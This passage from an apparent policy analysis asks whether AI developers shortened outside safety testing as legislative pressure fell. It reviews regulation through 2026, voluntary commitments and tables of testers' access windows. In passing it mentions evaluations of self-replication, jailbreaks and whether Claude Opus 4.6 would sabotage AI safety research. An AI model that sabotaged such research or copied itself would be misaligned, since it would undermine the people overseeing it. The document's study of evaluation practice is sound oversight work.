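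Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty to use external evaluators. Meta refused to sign. If the signatories kept up outside testing after August 2025 while Meta cut it, the Code would be a plausible reason for the difference.

For the first year of the rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European pressure was therefore medium until August 2026, because the law was certain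 but not yet enforceable, and high afterwards.

Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but has not passed them. Legislative pressure in Britain was therefore medium in the second half of 2024 and low afterwards.

### The federal threat returns

In early May 2026, the press reported that the Trump administration was considering a rule requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials had briefed Anthropic,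 Google and OpenAI that spring on an order that would have been mandatory in an early draft.

The order Trump signed on June 2 was voluntary and ruled out licensing. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) still describes it as a fundamental change from the administration's hands-off approach. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a 2026 Mondaq article by lawyers, suggests the order might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declined could face national security scrutiny and reputational harm.

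Legislative pressure returned two days later, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined outside audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the bill as the third attempt in Congress to establish federal primacy over state AI law, but unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered binding federal duties in return.

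The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Its requirements grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed it.
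- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted material at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development or release. Fines for breaking such an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. A safety framework would also have to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed the company's risk thresholds. This clause is the closest the bill comes to outside testing of the kind METR does, and it sets no minimum time or depth of access.

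None of this was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a vote in December. No bill from the package had yet reached the House floor. The White House continued to rely on voluntary measures, including an accord with leading companies that September. In October it announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force's members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

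The November elections made federal rules more likely. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. But the new Senate majority of 56 is short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the two thirds needed to override a veto. Keith reports that at a panel on December 1, neither Fiefia nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive law within a year, while a trade-group leader expected some movement but doubted how comprehensive it would be. Federal pressure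 was therefore medium from May to December 2026.

On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework, independent audits and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both safety concerns and business reasons, since large, well-funded companies could bear such reviews more easily than their rivals. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, though a company can consistently oppose a state law and want a federal one. If OpenAI now gains from regulation, a rise in its outside testing during 2026 could be an attempt to encourage a law rather than prevent one.

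### Periods for comparison

Legislative pressure had fallen at the US federal level by January 2025, but the states kept legislating and Europe's rules became stricter. The larger fall in the United States may have come nearly four months earlier with California's veto of SB 1047, which would have burdened developers more than Biden's order did. These dates divide the record into five periods.

| Period | US federal | US states | EU | UK |
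|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the veto: October 30, 2023 to September 29, 2024 | Medium | Medium, then high from August 2024 | Medium | Low, then medium from July 2024 |
| Changeover: September 30, 2024 to January 19, 2025 | Medium, falling after the election | Medium | Medium | Medium, then low from January 2025 |
| Federal low, before EU duties: January 20 to August 1, 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
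| Federal low, with EU duties: August 2, 2025 to April 30, 2026 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Federal return: May 1 to December 2026 | Medium | Medium | Medium, then high from August 2, 2026 | Low |

The best test of the forestalling hypothesis compares testing before the veto with testing between January 20 and August 1, 2025, when American pressure was clearly lower and the EU's duties had not yet begun. The later period covers only about six months of launches, and some developers may have needed longer to change their terms. Cuts as late as January 2026 would still fall within the year allowed for a delayed response, but after August 2025 the Code gave its signatories a reason to keep outside testers. In those later months, a cut by a signatory would be more striking because it would go against the Code, and continued testing would be weaker evidence about the hypothesis.

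Developers settle a tester's terms before they release a model, so a launch just after the start of a new period may reflect terms set in the previous one. Where the date of first access has been disclosed, it is better than the release date for assigning a launch to a period. Launches in April 2026 are especially hard to assign, because officials may have briefed the companies about mandatory review before the public heard of it.

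The return of the federal threat is a weaker test. The threat returned because models had become better at hacking, which may itself have made developers want more scrutiny, and three months later the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Longer or deeper access in this period could therefore have been a response to the federal threat, the models' hacking ability or the Commission's new power. The election of November 2026 is closer to a purely political change, but by early December developers had not had enough time to respond to it.

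## How far companies kept their 2023 and 2024 promises

The forestalling hypothesis predicts that outside testing fell as the threat of legislation receded, so checking it requires knowing how much testing took place while the threat was high. AI companies made two main sets of public safety promises in 2023 and 2024, and reviews of the earlier set give a rough estimate of that starting level.

### What the companies promised

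In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The most thorough study of how well the companies kept these commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, which also reproduces their wording.

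Outside testing is part of the first commitment. Companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", including "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases of models covered by the commitments. They also promised to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

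The White House promise set no minimum testing time or depth of access and named no tester. A company could invite two biologists to question a nearly finished chatbot for an afternoon and fairly claim to have drawn on independent experts. The European Code of Practice is far more specific and gives 20 business days as a guide for testing time. The White House promise also covered only public releases, so it did not oblige a company to let anyone test a model that only its own staff used.

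It is also unclear which models the promise covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promise would cover most flagship models released since. If it meant the day of each release, the promise would cover only models that beat every rival, and a company could launch the second-best model without outside testing. The September version instead compared a new model with the same company's most advanced one. This would cover a second-best model if it was more advanced than the company's earlier ones, but a company could still launch a smaller or cheaper model without outside testing.

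The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Read literally, the promise would matter most if no such regulations ever did. Under the forestalling hypothesis, however, companies would lose interest in testing in that same situation.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but according to Wang and colleagues it created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to inform the public. There was therefore no monitoring system to abolish when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

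Sixteen companies agreed to a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had already signed up to the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, so the Seoul list extended well beyond the United States. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 7, 2025. Some may have agreed months earlier, so the date does not prove that companies were still signing up after Trump took office.

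The Seoul commitments broadly aimed for better risk management, more accountability for safe development and release, and enough transparency towards outsiders. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, companies promised there to write policies explaining how they will assess risk and at what thresholds they will act to reduce it. A company can publish a detailed policy without giving any outside tester access to its models, so a count of published policies would not measure access.

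### The first anniversary

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reviewed the White House commitments a year after the first companies made them. The failings it found cannot be a reaction to the veto of SB 1047, because the bill was still before the California legislature at the time.

Much of the criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, and that vague wording made this easy. For example, companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their AI systems, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that a scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran schemes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

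He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, although the White House text names this ability. Meta replied that it did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. That answer is partly reasonable, since a model that cannot break into a computer will find it harder to install itself there. But a model might also rent a server with stolen or earned money, and Meta would learn little about that from a hacking test. Wang and colleagues, who had several more months of evidence, also found no public sign that either company tested for self-replication.

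Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, when the threat of state law was growing. The report concerns OpenAI's own tests, so it does not establish how long outside testers had. By this account, OpenAI was already rushing launches before legislative pressure fell, so a rushed launch in 2025 need not have resulted from the veto or the repeal.

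Even when companies claimed to have tested thoroughly, the public could not easily judge those claims. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies' red-teaming tested for or what the results were. Chris Painter of METR said that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. METR has an interest in such assessments because it conducts them, but Fergusson, who is outside the testing business, reached a similar view.

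Several other people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than a legislature could pass a law and lawmakers could see possible policies tried out. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president at Amazon, one of the signatories, said they had "served as a foundation" for the company's work with policymakers and governments. It is unclear from this remark whether Amazon used the commitments to head off a law or to offer lawmakers a model for one.

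MIT Technology Review ran its own review that month. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine asked the first seven signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. It found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information and reporting to the public, though it relied on short answers from the companies themselves.

### Scores for sixteen companies

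Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company received 1 point for an indicator if it had published enough to show that it was doing what the text required, and 0 if not. The researchers read the companies' own documents and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly because a company controls only what it publishes itself.

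Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people who each gave points to about half the combinations at random would agree about half the time. The scorers' agreement rate was only about halfway between that baseline and perfect agreement. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in companies' documents.

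The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13.3%.

The reported average is 52% in the abstract on the journal's web page, 54% in the published paper's abstract, and 53% in the longer preprint's abstract. The company scores listed in the text average 52.5%. Those scores include 36.7% each for Palantir and Scale AI, but the preprint's table of individual indicators lists 47% and 40%, respectively. Using the table's figures for those two companies raises the average to exactly 53.3%.

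Palantir's score also accounts for a larger discrepancy, over model weights. The average score for protecting them is 17% in the abstracts but 22.9% in the results section. The table of indicators gives Palantir full marks on this commitment, but the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. The average is 22.9% with Palantir's points and 17% without them. Companies scored lowest on this commitment by either figure, but they may have protected their weights better than the scores suggest, because describing defences in public can help a thief, as the paper acknowledges.

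The overall average, on the other hand, is probably too high. Half of the companies had no models that produced sound or images, and they received the points for watermarking by default. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls from 53% to 47%. Every company also received a point for joining a forum on safety practices because all of them belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but it was unclear whether members actually shared information about risks there.

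The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4% on average, while the other ten companies scored 40.7%. Membership itself earned a company two points for sharing information, or 6.7 percentage points, which explains only a small part of the gap. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its existing practices suited the commitments better.

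The large developers' high scores are consistent with the forestalling hypothesis, since a law on frontier models would affect them most. But these developers also have the most money for safety work and the most capable models to worry about, and some of the low scorers hardly develop models at all. Asking a company without a model to secure its weights makes little sense, so the paper recommends tailoring commitments to each company's role. It notes that the White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on sexual abuse images, where Meta and Microsoft took on different duties suited to their platforms.

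Wang's study cannot show that the promises changed any company's behaviour, because every company in it had signed and the researchers scored each one only once. King and Lenox, by contrast, could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. OpenAI, for example, might have hired outside red-teamers without promising the White House anything. Wang's team suggests that companies should report six months after making a commitment, partly so that readers can see which actions the companies would not otherwise have taken.

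### Who received credit for outside testing

Eight of the sixteen companies scored a point for external red-teaming. The table also shows scores for three related practices: red-teaming by the company's own staff, red-teaming that covers every risk named by the White House, and publishing adversarial test results.

| Company | Own staff | Outsiders | All named risks | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
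| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability AI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adobe, Apple, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More companies received credit for testing by outsiders than for testing by their own staff. One reason is the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. Participation in it is the only evidence the study cites for Cohere's and Nvidia's points. Both companies signed the White House commitments the following month, so they received credit for something they did before making the promise. The event also could not have tested Cohere's Command R or Nvidia's Nemotron-4,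 the models on which the study otherwise judged them, because both came out in 2024.

Google and Meta also took part in the challenge, but the study had other evidence for them as well. Google said it had also worked with a small set of independent groups, and Meta said outside experts had red-teamed its models. OpenAI had set up a standing network of experts, and its o1 system card described outside testing of all the risks on the White House list. OpenAI's arrangements were much more substantial than Cohere's single event, yet each company received one point.

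Some of the zeros are doubtful as well, because at least three of the eight companies that received one had claimed some testing by outsiders. Inflection said that it commissioned outside experts to red-team its models, but it scored zero because it gave no details. Apple reported red-teaming with both internal and external participants, which the scorers did not consider a "detailed" regime. For Amazon, the study records "no relevant evidence" of external red-teaming, but elsewhere it notes that Amazon had reported using external red-teaming without publishing the results. The scorers may have overlooked this or thought a bare mention insufficient.

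Microsoft reported building capacity for external red-teaming but did not make clear whether outside experts had ever tested its models. A score of zero seems fair in this case, though it reflects what Microsoft chose to explain.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks in the White House text. Google's report on Gemini covered weapons and societal risks but not the effects of connecting the model to tools and other systems. Meta and Amazon showed no testing of those effects or of self-replication. These gaps are more serious than a missing procedural detail because self-replication and tool use are close to the dangers METR studies.

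The column on published results gives the firmest evidence of broken promises, because in the sixth commitment companies promised to report how each model had fared in the adversarial tests they used to judge whether it was fit for release. Eleven companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, released no such results for their flagship models. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3, for instance, described its adversarial testing methods but not the results. Unless the scorers missed something, these companies broke their promise, however much testing they did in private. Companies had mostly not agreed to describe publicly how they kept their other commitments, so a zero in another column may only mean that a company did not disclose what it did.

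Of the eight companies credited with outside testing, only Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI also received credit for publishing adversarial results. Those results may not have come from outsiders, because a company could satisfy the sixth commitment with its own tests.

Companies sometimes disagreed with the assessors about what a promise meant. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing something beyond what was already public. Their reading better explains why sharing was a separate commitment, since another commitment already covered public reports. But companies only promised to "work toward information sharing", and that wording does not plainly exclude publication. On the stricter reading, only OpenAI and Anthropic shared information with government, through agreements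 that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Assessors also disagreed about OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting bugs. According to Transformer, the scheme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, saying that it had expanded the scheme to include such problems. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement, which predates Transformer's criticism, so a later rule change does not explain the disagreement. Anyone could look up the scheme's rules, but outsiders have much less information when they try to judge a private test under a non-disclosure agreement.

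### Why the scores cannot show a decline

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, three months after the veto of SB 1047 and three weeks before Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Although the paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, its scores don't cover companies' conduct under the new administration.

The scores would not reliably show a decline in the last three months of 2024 either. The researchers counted anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for one early event and keep it until the end, as Nvidia did with the challenge of August 2023. A company that invited outside experts to test its models throughout 2023, publicized it, and stopped the day after the veto might well keep its point. A better test for a decline would score each launch separately.

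The results can also miss individual launches because, where an indicator concerned a particular model, the study assessed only the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for OpenAI was o1. The hurried tests of GPT-4o therefore did not count against the company, and the researchers would not have used the evidence for them anyway because it came from the press. OpenAI received every available point for red-teaming. It may have earned those points with o1, but the score does not cover how it tested its other models that year.

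A score of 1 or 0 also does not measure how good the access was. A developer could give an outside tester 30 days with a model and its raw chain of thought, then a year later give the same tester three days with an ordinary chatbot. If it named the tester both times, it would score 1 both times.

Because the study relied on disclosure, a company that gives testers less access can also get a higher score. A company that gives METR access for a month but discloses nothing gets a zero, while one that gives a tester access for an afternoon and describes the visit at length may get a point. Testers can't always correct this publicly, since OpenAI's contracts require them to get its approval before publishing. Scores for external testing could also rise in 2026 simply because SB 53 requires disclosure, even if testers had less time and saw less than before.

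The study is more useful for choosing which companies to follow. A company that never let outsiders test its models has no access to withdraw, so its later behaviour can hardly support the hypothesis. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all develop leading models and had all published evidence of some outside testing by the end of 2024. If outside testing did decline when the threat of legislation receded, the change should be visible in the terms these four companies gave their testers from one launch to the next.

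## How many days outside testers were given

The number of days outside testers were given is hard to compare across launches. Many developers never disclose it, and those that do may use different end points or count only the time the tester spent working. Still, enough figures are public to follow two relationships over several launches, METR's with OpenAI and UK AISI's with Anthropic.

### The disclosed windows

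The fullest list is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled in 2026. Chen had Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then spot-checked and corrected the results, and he advises anyone who needs verified information to check the original documents. His entries for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies, gives the same starting date as Chen for UK AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says in its main text that outsiders had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in a footnote that they had less than a week. Chen quotes the footnote but wrongly credits it to "Stein et al."

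Most of the other rows below rely on Chen's quotations from system cards and METR's reports. A dash means the source in the last column gives no date.

| Model | Tester | First access | End of testing | Stated length | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teamers | Early March 2024 | Late June 2024 | – | May 13, 2024 | Chen |
| o1-mini | METR | August 28, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | 12 days | September 12, 2024 | Chen |
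| o1-preview | METR | September 3, 2024 | September 9, 2024 | 6 days | September 12, 2024 | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | Mostly one week | February 2025 | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | – | 7 days | February 2025 | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 15 days or three weeks | April 2025 | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside testers | – | – | One week | May 2025 | Charnock and colleagues |
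| GPT-5 | METR | July 10, 2025 | August 1, 2025 (first findings) | Three weeks | August 7, 2025 | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | September 22, 2025 | – | A week or less | September 29, 2025 | Chen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 4, 2025 | November 14, 2025 (first findings) | Two weeks | November 2025 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | November 13, 2025 | – | 8 days | November 24, 2025 | Chen |
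| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | – | One week | November 24, 2025 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | – | 3 working days | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | – | One week | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | January 24, 2026 | – | – | February 5, 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2, 2026 | April 9, 2026 | 8 days | April 2026 | Chen |
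| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | – | – | June 2026 | METR |

Even Chen's exact day counts are not always comparable. He counts METR's access to o1-preview, from September 3 to September 9, as six days, which includes only one of the end dates. He counts SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5, from April 2 to April 9, as eight days, which includes both. Counted the same way, SecureBio had one more day than METR, not two.

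OpenAI's system card for o3 gives 15 days, and METR's report gives three weeks. These figures may not conflict, since 15 working days make three weeks. If the 15 days are calendar days, METR had about two weeks.

The number of testers also matters. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, and a small non-profit could not do as much work in the same time. The table leaves Microsoft out because, as Chen notes, it is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent tester. Extra staff can only partly make up for a short testing period, because testers have to design an experiment and then debug it before they can trust the results.

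### METR's time with OpenAI's models

METR had o1-preview for six days, GPT-4.5 for seven days, o3 for 15 days or three weeks, GPT-5 for three weeks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks. These figures measure METR's time with the model or the length of its evaluation, not the time until release.

The shortest window was the six days OpenAI gave METR with o1-preview. METR had 12 days with o1-mini, the smaller model in the same launch. The threat of legislation was at its highest while METR was testing o1-preview, as SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. OpenAI opposed the bill, so under the forestalling hypothesis it had an unusually strong reason to treat outside testers generously that month.

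The windows then grew longer while American pressure was low. Testers got about as little time with GPT-4.5, launched a month after Trump revoked Biden's order, as with o1-preview. But they got at least twice as much with o3 in April 2025, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 began that July, before the EU's duties applied. The fairest test of the hypothesis is to compare launches before the veto with launches from January 20 to August 1, 2025. For METR's windows with OpenAI, the result goes against the hypothesis. Charnock and colleagues, who were not studying legislation, also noticed that some recent evaluations had allowed more time, although they found that testers still usually got days rather than weeks.

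The series is short, so one unusual launch could distort it. o1-preview and o1-mini came out together, so METR's record with OpenAI before the veto covers only one launch. With o1-mini's 12 days as the starting level, the series shows a cut at GPT-4.5 and an increase only from o3 onwards. OpenAI may also have guessed that Newsom would veto the bill. No earlier METR testing period is public, so six days may or may not have been less than METR was used to.

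METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, the day the final text of the EU Code came out. OpenAI must have arranged the access beforehand, so the final text cannot have prompted it. But the company knew that European duties were coming, so GPT-5 may not be a low-pressure case. Without it, o3 is the only evidence for longer windows under low pressure.

METR's testing time fell from three weeks for GPT-5 to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after the Code took effect, even though OpenAI then had a new reason to give testers more time. The second evaluation may simply have required less work, since it covered a coding model and METR could presumably reuse much of its full evaluation of GPT-5 from three months earlier. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 don't show a further fall, because SecureBio runs different tests and may always have had about a week.

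### The government institutes and Anthropic's models

UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models seems to shrink from a week to three days, with a small rise in between. Some of this apparent change comes from mixing calendar days with working days. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday and Anthropic released it the following Monday, leaving at most five working days before launch. In a passage Chen quotes, Anthropic said the arrangement was made at "fairly short notice".

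The eight days for Opus 4.5 began on Thursday, November 13. They were probably calendar days, because the eighth working day would have been launch day. If so, they included six working days. Counted in working days, the testing periods were therefore at most five days for Sonnet 4.5, six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 got about half as much time as Opus 4.5, a smaller cut than from eight days to three.

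The three days also covered only UK AISI's misalignment testing of Opus 4.6, specifically whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. In the system card, Anthropic also credits UK AISI and CAISI jointly with tests on weapons, hacking and safeguards, but does not say how long UK AISI spent on those. UK AISI might have had longer for them.

CAISI had one week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The week with Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming. METR also did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, in February 2025. About a week seems to have been normal for Anthropic's outside testers throughout 2025.

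None of these figures can be used to test the forestalling hypothesis, because every disclosed window for an Anthropic model falls after the veto and the repeal of Biden's order. Anthropic might have cut testers' time from a month in 2024 to a week, or given them a week all along. UK AISI's lower figure for Opus 4.6 came when American pressure had been steady for months and Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code, had reason to allow more time.

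In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was releasing models a month or two apart and giving outsiders only days to test them, which he considered too little. He had previously criticised OpenAI for narrow testing periods too. He did not conclude that the release was a mistake, and thought he would probably have been comfortable releasing the model with the existing precautions if the testing had been adequate.

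### The Financial Times report and GPT-4's six months

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week and quotes one of them: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months for GPT-4 with days for o3.

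OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had also said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints instead of the version it released. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

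The word "days" fits GPT-4.5, which METR had for a week that February. It fits METR's evaluation of o3 less well, since that took 15 days or three weeks. But o3 had not come out when the article appeared, and other groups may have had less time than METR. Eight sources are enough to make a general speedup credible, even if the newspaper's figure does not apply to every tester.

The six months for GPT-4 are harder to use. In the passage of the GPT-4 system card that Chen quotes, OpenAI says it began *recruiting* outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the March 2023 launch. It does not say when any of them first used the model or how many days they had it. The six months that Anderljung and colleagues cited likewise covered GPT-4's evaluation as a whole, and would have included an expert who joined in January 2023 and spent a weekend on the model. Comparing that period with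 METR's week on GPT-4.5 makes the decline look much larger than the public dates can establish.

Outside red-teamers had access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on May 13, and they continued until late June. Yet the Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its own tests of the model into a week. These accounts could both be true if outsiders spent two months on unfinished versions and staff then hurried through their checks of the nearly finished one. Ten weeks is the most access any one outside tester could have had before launch, and some may have had less, but OpenAI did not disclose individual periods of access.

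Even if OpenAI did cut testing from six months to days, the timing would not support the forestalling hypothesis. GPT-4 came out before Biden's order, SB 1047 and the EU negotiators' agreement on the AI Act. Its long evaluation took place when the United States was not close to adopting any binding rule on frontier models. The reported cuts also affected OpenAI's own staff, whose testing has nothing to do with impressing legislators. That suggests OpenAI was rushing generally, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition.

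### The benchmark of 20 business days

Nobody has shown how many days a good evaluation takes, but two documents from 2025 give the same rough number. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, says in a sentence Chen quotes that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". A small update to a familiar model could need less time under either document.

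The table below gives the disclosed windows in business days. The counts exclude weekends and the US Labor Day, though testers may have worked on those days to meet a deadline.

| Tester and model | End point | Business days | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Opus 4.6 (misalignment) | End of testing | 3 | 15% |
| METR, o1-preview | End of testing | 5 | 25% |
| METR, GPT-4.5 | End of access | 5 | 25% |
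| CAISI, Opus 4.6 (hacking) | End of testing | 5 | 25% |
| UK AISI, Sonnet 4.5 | Release | 5 at most | 25% |
| UK AISI, Opus 4.5 | End of testing | 6 | 30% |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | End of testing | 6 | 30% |
| METR, o1-mini | End of testing | 8 | 40% |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | End of testing | About 10 | 50% |
| METR, o3 | End of testing | 10 to 15 | 50–75% |
| METR, GPT-5 | First findings | 17 | 85% |

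None of these windows reaches 20 days. GPT-5 comes closest, and its count depends on where the window ends. METR had 17 business days before it gave OpenAI its first findings, but exactly 20 passed between first access and release. OpenAI could therefore claim to have met the benchmark, although Chen could not establish whether METR still had access in the final week, and findings that arrive that late leave a developer little time to act on them.

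For models released before July 2025, the benchmark measures only whether testers had adequate time, because the Code did not yet exist. For later models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed the Code, it comes closer to measuring compliance. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 days, but the Code only describes that figure as appropriate in most cases, so a developer can argue that its own case is different.

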